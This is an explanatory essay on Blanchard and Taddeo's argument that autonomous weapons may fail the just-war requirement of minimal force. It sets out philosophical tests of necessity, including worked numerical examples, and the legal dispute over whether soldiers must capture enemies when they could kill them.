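# Blanchard and Taddeo on Military Necessity, Minimal Force and Autonomous Weapons

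## What the paper asks, and how the test of necessity works

Just war theory is the philosophical tradition on when people may go to war and how they may fight. Its rules for how to fight are called *jus in bello*. Under one of these rules, necessity, harm in war is wrong if a less harmful act would have served the same military aim acceptably well. Part of this principle, the requirement of minimal force, limits how much force an army may use, even against enemy soldiers. Much of international humanitarian law (IHL), the treaties and customary rules that govern conduct in armed conflict, developed from the same tradition.

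In 2022 the *Journal of Military Ethics* published an article by Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo called "Jus in bello Necessity, The Requirement of Minimal Force, and Autonomous Weapons Systems". They ask whether weapons that select and attack targets by themselves can respect the requirement of minimal force, and they doubt it. Blanchard was then at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and artificial intelligence, and Taddeo was at both the Turing and the Oxford Internet Institute. Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, funded ethics fellowships for both of them at the Turing. The funding note to their companion article, *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (2022), describes that article as an overview of research sponsored by the Ministry of Defence and states that it does not represent the ministry's views.

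The companion article deals with the decision to go to war. Critics had objected that autonomous weapons, by sparing soldiers' lives, would make wars more frequent and help leaders persuade a reluctant public to support them. Blanchard and Taddeo reply that leaders who skip diplomacy act wrongly whatever weapons they have, and that just war theory leaves questions about weapons almost entirely to *jus in bello*. They also warn against confusing proportionality with precision. Proportionality is a judgment about a particular use of a weapon, not a property of the weapon like a small blast radius. Necessity also depends on how a weapon is used, so no weapon is necessary or unnecessary in itself.

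### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most widely shared definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross both use versions of it, and Lundgren and Wood report in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the UN's group of governmental experts agreed on similar wording for lethal systems in 2026. The definition is broad enough to include missiles that home in on radar signals, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines, so armies have had AWS for decades.

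Taddeo and Blanchard wanted a more exact definition. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), they compared twelve definitions from states and international bodies and found that they differed on basic points. The UK, for example, called a system "autonomous" only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which in their view no AI system could then do. A government using this definition could therefore renounce autonomous weapons without giving up any existing system.

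Their own definition starts with an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. An internal state is the system's configuration at a given moment, such as the values in a neural network during an operation. To count as an AWS, the agent must also have the purpose of exerting kinetic (physical) force on an object or person, and must be able to "identify, select or attack the target" without another agent's intervention. It "may also" be able to change its transition rules, which govern how it passes from one state to the next, and so learn while in use. Taddeo and Blanchard treat human control separately, since a weapon can operate without help and still have a supervisor who can stop it. A landmine falls outside the definition because it pursues no goal and is simply triggered by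 a footstep.

Lundgren and Wood, in a draft of November 2026, call this view "demanding" and find it too narrow in several respects. It excludes jamming and cyberattacks, which exert no kinetic force. It also depends on the purpose of a deployment, so a missile-armed drone is not an AWS when its owners send it out only for reconnaissance. Lundgren and Wood question the word "agent" too, because they take agency to imply an ability to bear responsibility, which would restrict AWS to the machines of science fiction.

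Lundgren and Wood's most serious objection is that the definition of an AWS settles the debate in advance. States have a legal duty to review new weapons before using them, and may not use a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A machine that rewrites its own program after its tests would probably break both rules. If the definition of an AWS requires such rewriting, then every AWS is illegal from the start. Lundgren and Wood add that Blanchard and Taddeo's later critiques, including the paper on necessity, rely on this definition and depend on the weapons continuing to learn and update in the field.

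Some of this criticism is mistaken. "Agent" is a technical term in computer science that doesn't imply moral responsibility, and Taddeo and Blanchard use it that way. They also write that rule-based systems qualify as well as learning ones, so the definition doesn't require learning. But the remark about the later critiques doesn't depend on how one reads the definition, and it affects how far the argument about minimal force extends. If that argument depends on a weapon's behaviour changing after testing, it applies only to weapons that learn in use, and not to the radar-seeking missiles and interceptors that armies already own. If it depends only on the absence of a human weighing the options at the moment of attack, it applies to those weapons too, and arguably to the landmines that the definition excludes.

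### Distinction, proportionality and necessity

An attack must pass three tests under IHL. Distinction permits attacks only on military objects and on combatants, the people who may lawfully fight and may lawfully be attacked. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Wood quotes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), requires the parties to "at all times distinguish between the civilian population and combatants". Proportionality forbids an attack whose harm, chiefly to civilians, is excessive compared with its military benefit. Necessity concerns what else the attacker could have done.

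Suppose two soldiers guard an ammunition dump in an empty desert. They leave at dusk, an hour before their replacements arrive. The attackers know that bombing the dump during that hour would destroy just as much ammunition at no added risk or disadvantage to themselves, but they bomb it at noon and kill both soldiers. Soldiers and ammunition are lawful targets, so the attack passes the test of distinction. It also passes proportionality, because there are no civilians for miles and the dump matters militarily. It fails necessity because the soldiers' deaths gained the attackers nothing. This assumes that enemy soldiers' deaths count at all, which some lawyers and philosophers dispute.

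Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, calls necessity the comparative version of proportionality. To judge proportionality, one weighs the benefits of a single act against its harms. Necessity also requires weighing the benefits and harms of each alternative, then asking whether the chosen act's additional benefits justify its additional harms. Hurka gives the example of the ban on explosive bullets. A soldier hit by an ordinary bullet is effectively out of the fight, so an explosion inside his body would add injury but no advantage.

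### Building the test

"Additional benefits" and "additional harms" still need explaining. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) explains them by finding the cases in which a simple rule from self-defence fails. The rule is that a defender may inflict a given harm only if he cannot stop the attack by harming the attacker less. For example, he may not kill his attacker if breaking her leg would save him.

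Now suppose he could shoot her in the arm or in the leg. Both shots would stop her and hurt her equally, but the shot at her leg might also hit a bystander. The simple rule treats the two shots as equal, which is plainly wrong. So the test has to count harm to everyone and weight it, because an injury to a bystander matters more than the same injury to the attacker.

Chances of success further complicate the test. Suppose that disarming the attacker would break her rib and has a 0.5 chance of working, while shooting her dead has a 0.9 chance. If the rule demands the least harmful act that might work, the defender has to try disarming her, even if the chance were only 0.1, so the rule ignores the risk to his own life. Another rule could let him choose the option most likely to work, as long as killing is proportionate to the threat he faces. But then he may kill her even when disarming her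 has a 0.85 chance, which improves his chance of success by only 0.05. Lazar tries a few thresholds between these extremes and concludes that each one faces the same sort of counterexample. He instead compares the options in pairs, considering the harm inflicted and the harm prevented together.

Applied to an attack in war, the procedure runs like this:

1. List the acts that are actually available, including doing nothing.
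2. For each act, estimate its chance of success, the harm it risks to the enemy and to bystanders, and the risk it leaves to one's own side. Weight each harm by how much it matters morally.
3. Compare the proposed act with every less harmful act on the list, and ask each time whether the extra risk it removes justifies the extra harm it risks. If the answer is no even once, the act is unnecessary.

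Lazar gives a numerical example. One option inflicts 10 units of harm and prevents 10, while another inflicts 15 and prevents 14. Choosing the second means inflicting five more units of harm to prevent four more, so one unit serves no purpose and the second option fails the test of necessity.

Several options can be "necessary" in this sense, and the defender may then choose the most effective of them. Lawyers have also had to loosen the word. *Unnecessary Self-defence*, an article on criminal law, distinguishes "strictly" necessary force from "reasonably" necessary force and rejects the first standard as too strict. When doing nothing is one of the options, comparing an act with it is the proportionality test, so an act that passes every comparison is also proportionate. A proportionate act can still be unnecessary, as the noon bombing in the desert shows.

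### Why the test depends on the evidence

Every figure in the procedure is an estimate, and Lazar uses the one a reasonable person would make from the evidence available at the time. In one of his cases, a defender shoots an attacker dead without knowing that a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. Although her death was unnecessary given all the facts, shooting her was the least harmful way to survive given the evidence he had. In another case, the defender could shoot an attacker who is standing beside a bystander, but he throws a grenade at the attacker instead. By luck nobody dies, but he still broke the rule because the evidence showed that the grenade risked far more harm than the shot.

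Lazar judges necessity by the available evidence rather than the facts because a standard based on the facts would forbid too much. Almost anyone who can shoot an attacker dead could have disabled her instead, given perfect knowledge of where and at what angle to aim. If such knowledge set the standard, hardly any killing in self-defence or in war would be necessary, and pacifism would follow directly. Lazar aims this argument at readers who already reject pacifism on other grounds, and it won't persuade anyone else. He also leaves open when evidence counts as available, which is a large gap for an army. A commander may have a drone overhead whose pictures nobody has looked at. If those pictures count as available evidence, a strike that seemed necessary to the commander may not have been.

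### A worked example

In an invented example, an army wants to put an isolated radar post out of action. Its planners expect a missile strike to kill 4 of the crew and nobody on their own side. A night raid is just as likely to disable the radar, and they expect it to cause 0.2 deaths among the crew (for example, a one-in-five chance of a single death) and 0.5 among the raiders.

The strike risks 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 more enemy deaths than the raid to avoid 0.5 deaths on one's own side. If *w* enemy soldiers' lives weigh as much as one life on one's own side, the strike passes only when 0.5 × *w* is greater than 3.8, so *w* must be greater than 7.6.

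So if all soldiers' lives count equally, the strike fails by a wide margin. But Hurka reports that on standard military views, killing a hundred or even a thousand enemy soldiers is not disproportionate if that is what it takes to save one of one's own. At such rates the strike passes easily. He defends steeply discounting enemy soldiers' lives on the grounds that volunteers have accepted that the enemy may kill them, much as boxers accept punches. He also describes a softer view, on which conscripts' deaths weigh more and their attackers must take greater risks to spare them. On that view, the same strike on the same evidence could be necessary against volunteers but not against conscripts.

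Even a modest difference in the chances of success can lower the threshold substantially. Suppose the strike works nine times in ten and the raid seven times in ten, and that a radar left working would lead to 5 deaths among the army's aircrews. The strike prevents a further 0.2 × 5 = 1 expected death, or 1.5 in all, so it passes once *w* is above about 2.5, a third of the discount required when the chances were equal.

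War further complicates this weighing of harms and benefits. Hurka holds that military benefits count only if they serve a just cause, so an aggressor's soldiers could never pass the test, however little harm they did. Blanchard and Taddeo follow the traditional view that conduct in war has its own rules, which apply whichever side is in the right. Lazar is concerned with uncertainty. Someone defending himself at home can see the threat and knows that stopping the attacker ends it. A soldier often cannot tell whether his side's war is justified, or whether killing a particular enemy will bring victory any closer. Because of these doubts, the harm he inflicts counts for more and the harm he prevents counts for less. Much of the killing even in a justified war would then be unnecessary by the standard of private self-defence, so Lazar concludes that war must have a more permissive standard.

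Lazar also thinks the test applies to an army as a whole. Suppose three people each face a killer. Alone, each can survive only by killing his attacker, but together they could subdue all three attackers without a death. If each acts alone, each may pass the test individually, but as a group they have killed three people needlessly. Armies exist to plan together, so he holds them to the group's standard. For the radar post, the test therefore covers more options than the missile crew has. If another unit could have jammed the radar just as effectively, at no risk to anyone, the strike and the raid both fail the test.

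## Blanchard and Taddeo's argument and what they recommend

Blanchard and Taddeo take their account of necessity from just war theory. They argue that earlier writing on AWS overlooks the requirement of minimal force, and so discounts combatants' obligations to one another.

Necessity appears in the usual lists of principles that AWS must meet, including those in Blanchard and Taddeo's other articles, but most of the debate has been about other things. In their article on the decision to go to war, they name the main disputes: who bears responsibility when a weapon goes wrong, whether letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, how much control humans must keep, and whether a machine can tell combatants from civilians. The dignity objection covers enemy soldiers, but it concerns who decides to kill them, not whether killing them is necessary.

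The gap matters because an AWS that recognised soldiers perfectly and never hurt a civilian could still kill soldiers needlessly, as the noon bombing in the desert did. Of the three tests under IHL, only necessity gives much protection to soldiers who are still fighting, and better target recognition does little to help an AWS meet it.

Blanchard makes a related complaint in *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023), which he wrote after the San Francisco police proposed using bomb disposal robots for deadly force. Journalists wrongly described those robots as AWS, but he thinks the mistake raises a fair question about what would happen if police did use AWS. He argues that the existing debate does little to answer it, because it follows a "killing paradigm" that treats death as the standard harm and understands every other harm by comparison with it. He wants more research on what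 else autonomous force could threaten, such as freedom from domination. Although he is writing about force outside war, his criticism also applies to minimal force, because a rule against using more force than necessary covers needless wounds as well as needless deaths, and a debate only about killing leaves out the wounds.

### The argument in steps

The numbered version here is a reconstruction from the paper's central thesis and Blanchard and Taddeo's related articles. They don't give this list themselves.

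1. Combatants owe one another a duty to use no more force than their military aim requires, whichever side has the just cause. (Moral)
2. Whether an attack meets this duty depends on the alternatives available in the circumstances of that attack. (Moral)
3. Those circumstances often change between the moment someone activates a weapon and the moment it strikes. (Military practice)
4. Nobody needs to intervene once an AWS is active, so either people compare the alternatives in advance, or the weapon has to compare them. (Technology)
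5. People cannot reliably predict how an AWS will behave in new conditions, so a comparison they make in advance may be wrong. (Technology)
6. An AWS may be unable to make the comparison itself. (Technology)
7. People may not use a weapon unless they have good grounds to expect that its use will meet the duty. (Moral)

Therefore, people may not use an AWS when they lack those grounds, and with many AWS they may lack them.

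The duty between combatants is the paper's own thesis. The claim that an AWS acts without further intervention follows from the definition of an AWS. The premises about changing circumstances and about needing good grounds are additions, and the conclusion wouldn't follow without them.

Blanchard and Taddeo discuss prediction most fully in a later paper with Novelli and colleagues, *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They define the "predictability problem" as the limited certainty with which anyone can predict an AWS's behaviour once it is in use. The problem is bounded, because a machine's hardware and software limit what it can do. It also varies in degree, from mechanical systems that hardly adapt at all to systems so erratic that no military would want them.

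Unpredictability is also the core problem in Taddeo's book, *The ethics of artificial intelligence in defence* (2024). Iraj Abid, who reviewed the book for Modern Diplomacy (2026), reports that Taddeo attributes it partly to machine learning, but also to the conditions of an operation, the way people and machines work together, the handling of data, and "technical debt", the problems that build up from shortcuts in software. If she is right, a weapon that learns nothing in the field can still behave in ways its users did not predict. This matters for Lundgren and Wood's remark that the argument about necessity depends on weapons that keep learning. Learning makes prediction harder, but the reconstructed argument requires only that prediction be hard enough to prevent a sound comparison of alternatives.

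Several of the hazards that Blanchard and colleagues list affect how much force a weapon uses. One is the payload, since a drone that carries only cluster munitions cannot produce a smaller blast. Another is range and duration, because when a weapon works hundreds or thousands of miles from its control station, its operators know less about the situation and have less time to respond. They also mention badly specified reward functions, the scores that a learning system tries to maximise. If designers rewarded a weapon for every target it destroyed without penalising it for the force it used, training would favour overkill.

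These articles offer the least support for the premise that an AWS may be unable to compare the alternatives. It is also the premise that technical progress is most likely to overturn, because it concerns what machines can do at a given time.

Blanchard and Taddeo set a condition for AWS and doubt that the weapons can meet it, but their argument could still allow a weapon or a mission that does. They are also cautious in their article on the decision to go to war, where they reject two objections to AWS but add that this doesn't make the weapons acceptable or justifiable.

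### Safeguards in design and deployment

Blanchard and colleagues also list measures that would lower the risks of AWS in general. The middle column of the table adapts each measure to the aim of minimal force.

| Safeguard | What a designer or commander would have to do | Premise that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe mechanisms, such as dividing tasks between person and machine | Make the weapon stop, or pass the decision to a person, when it cannot tell whether a milder option would work | The weapon may be unable to compare alternatives |
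| Geofencing (confining the weapon to a set area) and time limits | Keep the area and the period small enough for the planners' comparison to remain valid | Circumstances change after activation |
| Remote deactivation, and ways to halt or suspend an attack | Keep a working link to the weapon and a person with the authority and information to use it | Circumstances change, and behaviour is hard to predict |
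| Effective warnings | Where surprise isn't essential, give enemy soldiers a chance to leave or surrender | Combatants owe one another minimal force |
| Changing the time of an attack | Choose the hour when the fewest soldiers, as well as the fewest civilians, are present | Combatants owe one another minimal force |
| Certification, outside audits, data standards and supervised trials | Test for excessive force as well as for wrong targets | Behaviour is hard to predict |
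| Liability rules, transparency and compulsory reporting | Record which alternatives the planners considered and why they rejected them | Users need good grounds before an attack |

Applying the measures to enemy soldiers means extending them somewhat, because Blanchard and colleagues are mostly concerned with other people. They propose changing the time of an attack to spare civilians, and programming weapons not to attack in populated areas. They count combatants among the people whom AWS may harm, but the sources of vulnerability they mention are poor training, unfamiliarity with the weapons and over-reliance on them, which are mainly problems for soldiers on the weapon's own side. They too give little attention to enemy soldiers, whose neglect Blanchard and Taddeo criticised in 2022.

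The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended the simpler policy that "unpredictable autonomous weapon systems should be expressly ruled out", chiefly because their effects may be indiscriminate. Blanchard and colleagues reply in the paper that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban needs a threshold. They add that a very unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm.

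### Weighing the risks

To find a threshold, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The size of a risk depends on the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what measures are in place to respond. Assessors then use a grid of five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood to give each risk one of four ratings, from negligible to extreme.

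Ratings on their illustrative grid can jump sharply, with a "serious" harm rated negligible if its likelihood is below 0.2 but high if it is between 0.2 and 0.4. They therefore want assessors to consider the strength of the evidence behind each estimate. An unlikely event may deserve the same rating as a likelier one if the evidence that it is unlikely is weak. Suppose testers estimate a 0.1 chance that a weapon will cause serious and needless harm. If they tested it only in a desert and the army plans to use it in a city, their evidence is weak, and the rating could go from negligible to high without any change in the estimate.

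A rating alone doesn't settle whether to allow a weapon. That also depends on how much risk a community will accept, which Blanchard and colleagues express with a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *Wₓ*) ÷ (*C* × *Wᵧ*)

Here *I* is how far the weapon interferes with a principle, such as distinction, and *Wₓ* is how much the community values that principle in the abstract. *C* is the concrete importance of the competing interest that the weapon serves, such as national security, and *Wᵧ* is that interest's abstract value. The higher the result, the stronger the case for protecting the principle. A weapon may be broadly acceptable, acceptable under conditions, or unacceptable in a particular setting, depending on the balance.

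Blanchard and Taddeo decline to put in any numbers, because states don't agree on the risks and the figures could look arbitrary. Invented numbers can show how the formula would apply to minimal force. Suppose a weapon interferes with the principle severely (*I* = 4), the community gives the principle a middling value (*Wₓ* = 2), the weapon contributes moderately to security (*C* = 2), and security itself has a high value (*Wᵧ* = 4). The result is 8 ÷ 8 = 1, an even balance. If the community cares less about sparing enemy soldiers and lowers *Wₓ* to 1, the result falls to 0.5 and the balance favours the weapon, so the outcome still depends on the disputed question of how much an enemy soldier's life is worth.

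A more serious problem is that the formula tests proportionality, as Blanchard and colleagues say, and so does not compare the weapon with less harmful alternatives. The missile strike on the radar post could score well even if another unit could have jammed the radar. Counting in *C* only the benefit the weapon adds over the less harmful alternative could repair the formula. As that benefit shrinks towards zero, the result grows without limit, and the strike fails the test.

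Blanchard and colleagues would leave the question of whose tolerance for risk should count to an international forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, though they admit that a "global community" is hard to define. If the forum agreed on thresholds, someone would still have to check that states kept to them. The existing legal duty to review new weapons could be used for this, but Blanchard and colleagues doubt that it is suited to the task at present.

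### Taddeo's verdict on lethal weapons

Taddeo's book goes further than either paper, and its last three chapters cover the definition of AWS, moral responsibility for what they do, and whether just war theory permits them. Abid reports that Taddeo holds only humans responsible for an AWS's actions, but finds this responsibility hard to assign to particular people because the weapons are unpredictable and many people help design them. Her solution is a "moral gambit", in which people accept responsibility in advance for everything the weapon does, including what they didn't intend.

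Taddeo thinks this gambit may be acceptable for non-lethal systems, but she rules it out for lethal ones because the people who take it are gambling with other people's lives. According to Abid, she also holds that it violates distinction and moral equality. Moral equality usually means that soldiers on both sides have the same rights and duties in battle.

This is a firmer answer than the 2022 paper's doubt or the risk paper's case-by-case assessment, and it seems to rest on different grounds. Abid includes necessity among the principles that AWS must meet, but doesn't mention minimal force. The argument from minimal force may still appear in the book's final chapter. But Taddeo's case against lethal AWS, as Abid presents it, doesn't depend on that argument, because someone who thought that soldiers owe their enemies no restraint in how much force they use could still object to gambling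 with civilians' lives. Moral equality is closer to the 2022 argument, since it also concerns what soldiers on opposing sides owe one another. However, two soldiers could have equal rights under a rule that let each use unlimited force against the other, so moral equality alone doesn't establish a duty of minimal force.

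## Whether soldiers owe enemy soldiers minimal force

Blanchard and Taddeo start from the premise that enemy soldiers owe one another restraint. Without this duty, an army would not wrong enemy soldiers by using a weapon incapable of restraint.

Suppose a patrol of five finds an enemy soldier asleep and alone in a barn, with his rifle out of reach. They could tie his hands before he woke fully, at no added risk to themselves, and a truck is waiting to take him to a prison camp. They shoot him instead. Philosophers disagree about whether the patrol wronged him, and lawyers disagree about whether it broke the law.

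### The moral case for restraint

Traditional just war theory gives the sleeping man little protection. It treats every combatant as "liable" to attack, meaning that the enemy does not wrong him by harming him, so harm to combatants doesn't count when theorists ask whether a war is proportionate. In *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2016) disagrees. Outside war, a defender can use too much force against someone who poses only a slight threat, and McMahan sees no reason why war should be different. Some soldiers on the unjust side are blameless and almost certain to contribute nothing significant to the war. Capturing such a soldier might be proportionate even though killing him would not be, unless he became dangerous while resisting.

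Necessity adds a further limit. McMahan imagines two ways of saving 100 civilians from unjust attackers. One has a 99 per cent chance of success and kills ten of the attackers. The other is certain to work and harms no attackers but kills two bystanders. He thinks the first is clearly better, although it kills more people and is slightly less likely to succeed. He concludes that necessity requires the morally best of the proportionate options, leaving aside burdens on the defenders. In the barn case, that option is capture, which works just as well and harms nobody. But the example of the civilians also shows how little weight an enemy soldier's life may have, since McMahan prefers killing ten attackers to killing two bystanders.

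McMahan's duty also differs from the one Blanchard and Taddeo need, because it depends on which side is in the right. He argues that nobody can sensibly weigh the chance of achieving an unjust aim against harm to innocent people, so soldiers with an unjust cause often cannot apply the full principle. They still have a simpler duty not to cause gratuitous harm, so if two methods are equally likely to work, they should choose the one that harms fewer bystanders. The same reasoning should protect soldiers on the just side, whom McMahan also regards as innocent in the relevant sense. The patrol should therefore have taken the sleeping man alive whichever side it was on, but this shared duty is certain only where restraint has no disadvantage.

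In *Limiting the Killing in War*, Dill and Shue (2012) give a different argument for a rule that applies to both sides. They argue that wars are fights between groups, and that soldiers rarely know whether a particular enemy deserves to be attacked, or even whether their own cause is just. Rules based on each person's moral rights would therefore be unworkable, or would permit many wrongful killings while presenting them as justified. Since rules cannot separate the justified killings from the rest, Dill and Shue want the rules to limit all killing as far as possible without ruling out war itself.

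Blanchard and Taddeo's test is military necessity, which they measure against the single goal of weakening the enemy's military forces. They take this goal from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the treaty that banned explosive bullets. Under this test, an army may not bomb a city to break civilian morale, even if that would end the war sooner, because such bombing weakens the enemy's forces only indirectly.

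Capturing a soldier removes him from the enemy's forces just as killing him does, so this test seems to condemn the shooting in the barn. Yet Dill and Shue concede that rules of war "cannot in general restrict the killing of combatants", and that their framework leaves combatants' moral rights unprotected. They want soldiers to have a clear rule, which is to attack only combatants. But they deny that more killing means more success, citing the trench warfare of the First World War and the American body counts in Vietnam. Their argument supports restraint as a policy for armies, but it does not give the sleeping man a claim against the patrol.

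### The legal case for restraint

Article 35(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I forbids weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". This ban protects soldiers who are still fighting. In 1996 the International Court of Justice described unnecessary suffering as harm "greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". It would be odd for the law to forbid a bullet that wounds a soldier more than necessary but allow an ordinary bullet that kills him needlessly. But the article concerns the nature of weapons and methods, and a rifle is an ordinary weapon, so the wording doesn't settle what the patrol may do.

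The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further in Section IX of its 2009 guidance, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, where it states that force against a lawful target "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". The ICRC notes that the treaties ban particular weapons and methods but otherwise don't regulate how much force an attacker may use against a lawful target. It argues that a person's lack of protection from attack doesn't give the enemy an unlimited right to kill him. It bases the limit on military necessity and humanity, two principles that underlie all of international humanitarian law.

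The ICRC gives the example of an insurgent commander who visits relatives in a government-controlled area without his weapons or uniform. He remains a lawful target, but the police may be able to arrest him without deadly force. The ICRC expects its rule to matter most where one side controls the ground, as in this example, and to add little in large battles. It also accepts that soldiers can hardly be required to take extra risks to capture an armed enemy. Within those limits, it endorses the maxim of Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the organisation, that soldiers should capture an enemy rather than wound him, and wound him rather than kill him.

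The guidance binds no state, so a treaty would be a stronger basis for the rule. In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, the legal scholar Ryan Goodman (2013) argues that one exists. He reads Article 35 as a ban on manifestly unnecessary killing. He also argues that Article 41, which protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, covers a soldier who is completely defenceless and at the enemy's mercy. One of his test cases is a fighter who has lost his last weapon and is surrounded by armed enemies, but shouts that he will not surrender. In a reply to critics on Lawfare, a legal website, Goodman describes his position as a "lesser evil" rule that applies, for example, when capture is equally effective and puts the attackers at no risk.

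Both the ICRC and Goodman would call the shooting in the barn unlawful. Goodman adds that breaking the rule need not be a crime.

### The case against a legal duty

Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) reject this reading of the law in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*. Three of the four spent more than 20 years each in the US Army, and they begin with how the Army trains soldiers. The standard American carbine can fire three rounds with each pull of the trigger, and soldiers learn to aim those rounds at the centre of the body. The purpose is to disable an enemy completely and without hesitation once they have identified him.

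On their account, the law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants because of their status, at any time and place, and with deadly force as a first resort. That authority ends only when wounds, sickness or capture put the enemy out of action, or when he surrenders, which he must make clear. The man in the barn is healthy and has not been captured or surrendered, so the patrol may shoot him.

In support of this, they point out that Additional Protocol I, which they consider the most humanitarian treaty on the conduct of war, imposes no duty to use the least harmful means against combatants, and that its proportionality rule protects only civilians. They also contrast war with policing. A police officer responds to the threat that one individual poses, but in war the threat comes from an organised force, and the sleeping man belongs to that force until something stops him from acting under its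 orders. Finally, they argue that soldiers need clear rules, because a soldier who has to work out whether capture is feasible may hesitate and die, and investigators would struggle to judge his decision afterwards.

Corn and colleagues also reject a precedent that supporters of the duty often cite. Israel's High Court required the army to use less harmful means, where feasible, against people taking part in hostilities in the West Bank. But the court classified those people as civilians, so it did not decide what soldiers owe enemy combatants.

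Several other lawyers agree that the ICRC went beyond existing law. Hays Parks, a retired US colonel, called its theory "flawed beyond repair". Michael Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, his reply to Goodman, calls the obligation "purported". Jann Kleffner asked in the title of his 2012 article on Section IX whether it meant the end of *jus in bello* proportionality "as we know it". Goodman notes that Kleffner also points out that the ICRC didn't base its rule on the ban on unnecessary suffering, which is Goodman's own legal basis. Even someone who wants more protection for soldiers may regard such a duty as a reform. Gabriella Blum, in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, proposes amending existing doctrines so that attackers would spare combatants who pose no real threat and prefer capture to killing.

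The treaty's silence is good evidence against a general duty to capture, but weaker evidence against Goodman's narrow rule, because he relies on broad words in the treaty whose scope is disputed. The argument from hesitation is strongest in a firefight and very weak in the barn, where the patrol has time to look around. Corn and colleagues acknowledge that their rule allows soldiers to kill someone who poses little or no threat at that moment, but they think having a clear rule justifies this.

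The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. The experts the ICRC consulted were divided over whether soldiers must capture an enemy when they can. But none of them claimed that soldiers must take greater risks to spare an enemy, or that they may lawfully kill one when there is manifestly no military necessity. Corn and colleagues could accept both points and still defend the patrol, because they think an able-bodied enemy's status is enough to make attacking him necessary.

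### Three meanings of necessity

Part of the dispute comes from the word itself. Jens Ohlin and Larry May separate three meanings in *Necessity in International Law* (2016), as Shue (2018) explains in his review of the book:

- An exception: necessity excuses an army for breaking a rule. German generals used this defence after the Second World War for killing civilians in reprisal, and, as Schmitt recounts, an American tribunal rejected it.
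- A permission: soldiers may do whatever helps to defeat the enemy, unless a specific rule forbids it.
- A restraint: soldiers may not cause harm that serves no military purpose.

Ohlin and May hold that necessity in IHL mainly permits force, a role inherited from the Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863. In their view, most limits on force come from specific bans, such as the ban on attacking civilians, and necessity itself rules out only acts that bring no military advantage. On this reading, the shooting in the barn is probably lawful, because it removes an able-bodied soldier from the enemy's ranks.

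The British military manual shows how easily necessity can go from sounding like a restraint to sounding like a permission. In the 2004 edition, which the ICRC quotes, necessity permits "only that degree and kind of force" which the purpose of the conflict requires. The version as amended in 2010, which Shue quotes, begins with a belligerent's "right to apply any measures" required for success, and omits "only" from the later sentence about degree and kind of force. Both versions still mention the minimum expenditure of life.

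Distinguishing these meanings removes some of the disagreement. A soldier's status as a lawful target shows that the enemy has permission to attack him, but not that the permission is unlimited, so Corn and colleagues cannot refute Section IX by appealing to status alone. The ICRC, in turn, cannot prove a duty to capture by quoting manuals that may only describe a permission. Dill and Shue make necessity the main guide to conduct, but this would not let armies excuse atrocities, as some may worry. They treat necessity as a restraint rather than an exception to other rules, so an attack must be both necessary and otherwise lawful. Shue seems to have changed emphasis. In 2012 he and Dill described necessity in modern law as only a limit on force, but in 2018 he found Ohlin and May's case for a permission "very convincing".

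Scholars still disagree about whether soldiers should judge necessity for each enemy or for the enemy force as a whole. Ohlin and May reject a least-harmful-means test because it would require soldiers to assess how well each opponent could defend himself, a judgment they say even juries find hard.

### When capture carries a risk

Now suppose that tying up the sleeping man carries a one-in-a-hundred chance that a member of the patrol will die, while shooting him carries none. Shooting him kills one enemy soldier to avoid 0.01 expected deaths in the patrol. It passes Lazar's test only if the life of one patrol member weighs more than 100 enemy lives. Anyone who gives an enemy life more than a hundredth of the weight of a patrol member's life must conclude that the patrol should take the risk.

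Neither Section IX nor the basic form of Goodman's rule requires this of them. Goodman also considers a stricter version, under which attackers would need a definite military advantage, not just convenience. It would prohibit ten soldiers from shooting an unarmed man because walking back to camp with a prisoner takes longer. But even the lawyers most sympathetic to enemy soldiers require much less than the full moral test does.

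### If the duty is moral but not legal

Blanchard and Taddeo's argument is moral, so it can still be right even if Corn and colleagues are right about the law. In that case, though, its conclusion could not be legally enforced. Lawyers reviewing a new AWS could reject it for failing to distinguish soldiers from civilians, or for causing the kind of injury that Article 35(2) forbids, but not merely because it would kill soldiers whom its users could have captured. A commander who used it that way would break no law.

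The argument would also lose some of its force as a claim about both sides. IHL applies equally to aggressors and defenders, but a moral duty applies equally only if the theory behind it gives both sides that duty. Under McMahan's theory, the two sides share a ban on gratuitous harm and little more. Blanchard and Taddeo would have to defend the traditional view that both sides have equal duties, which McMahan attacks.

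Governments could still adopt minimal force as their own policy. In *Military Necessity as Normative Indifference*, Nobuo Hayashi (2013) argues that military necessity permits armies to pursue success but never obliges them to. An army that spares an enemy for humane reasons therefore does not act against military necessity, even if it gives up an advantage.

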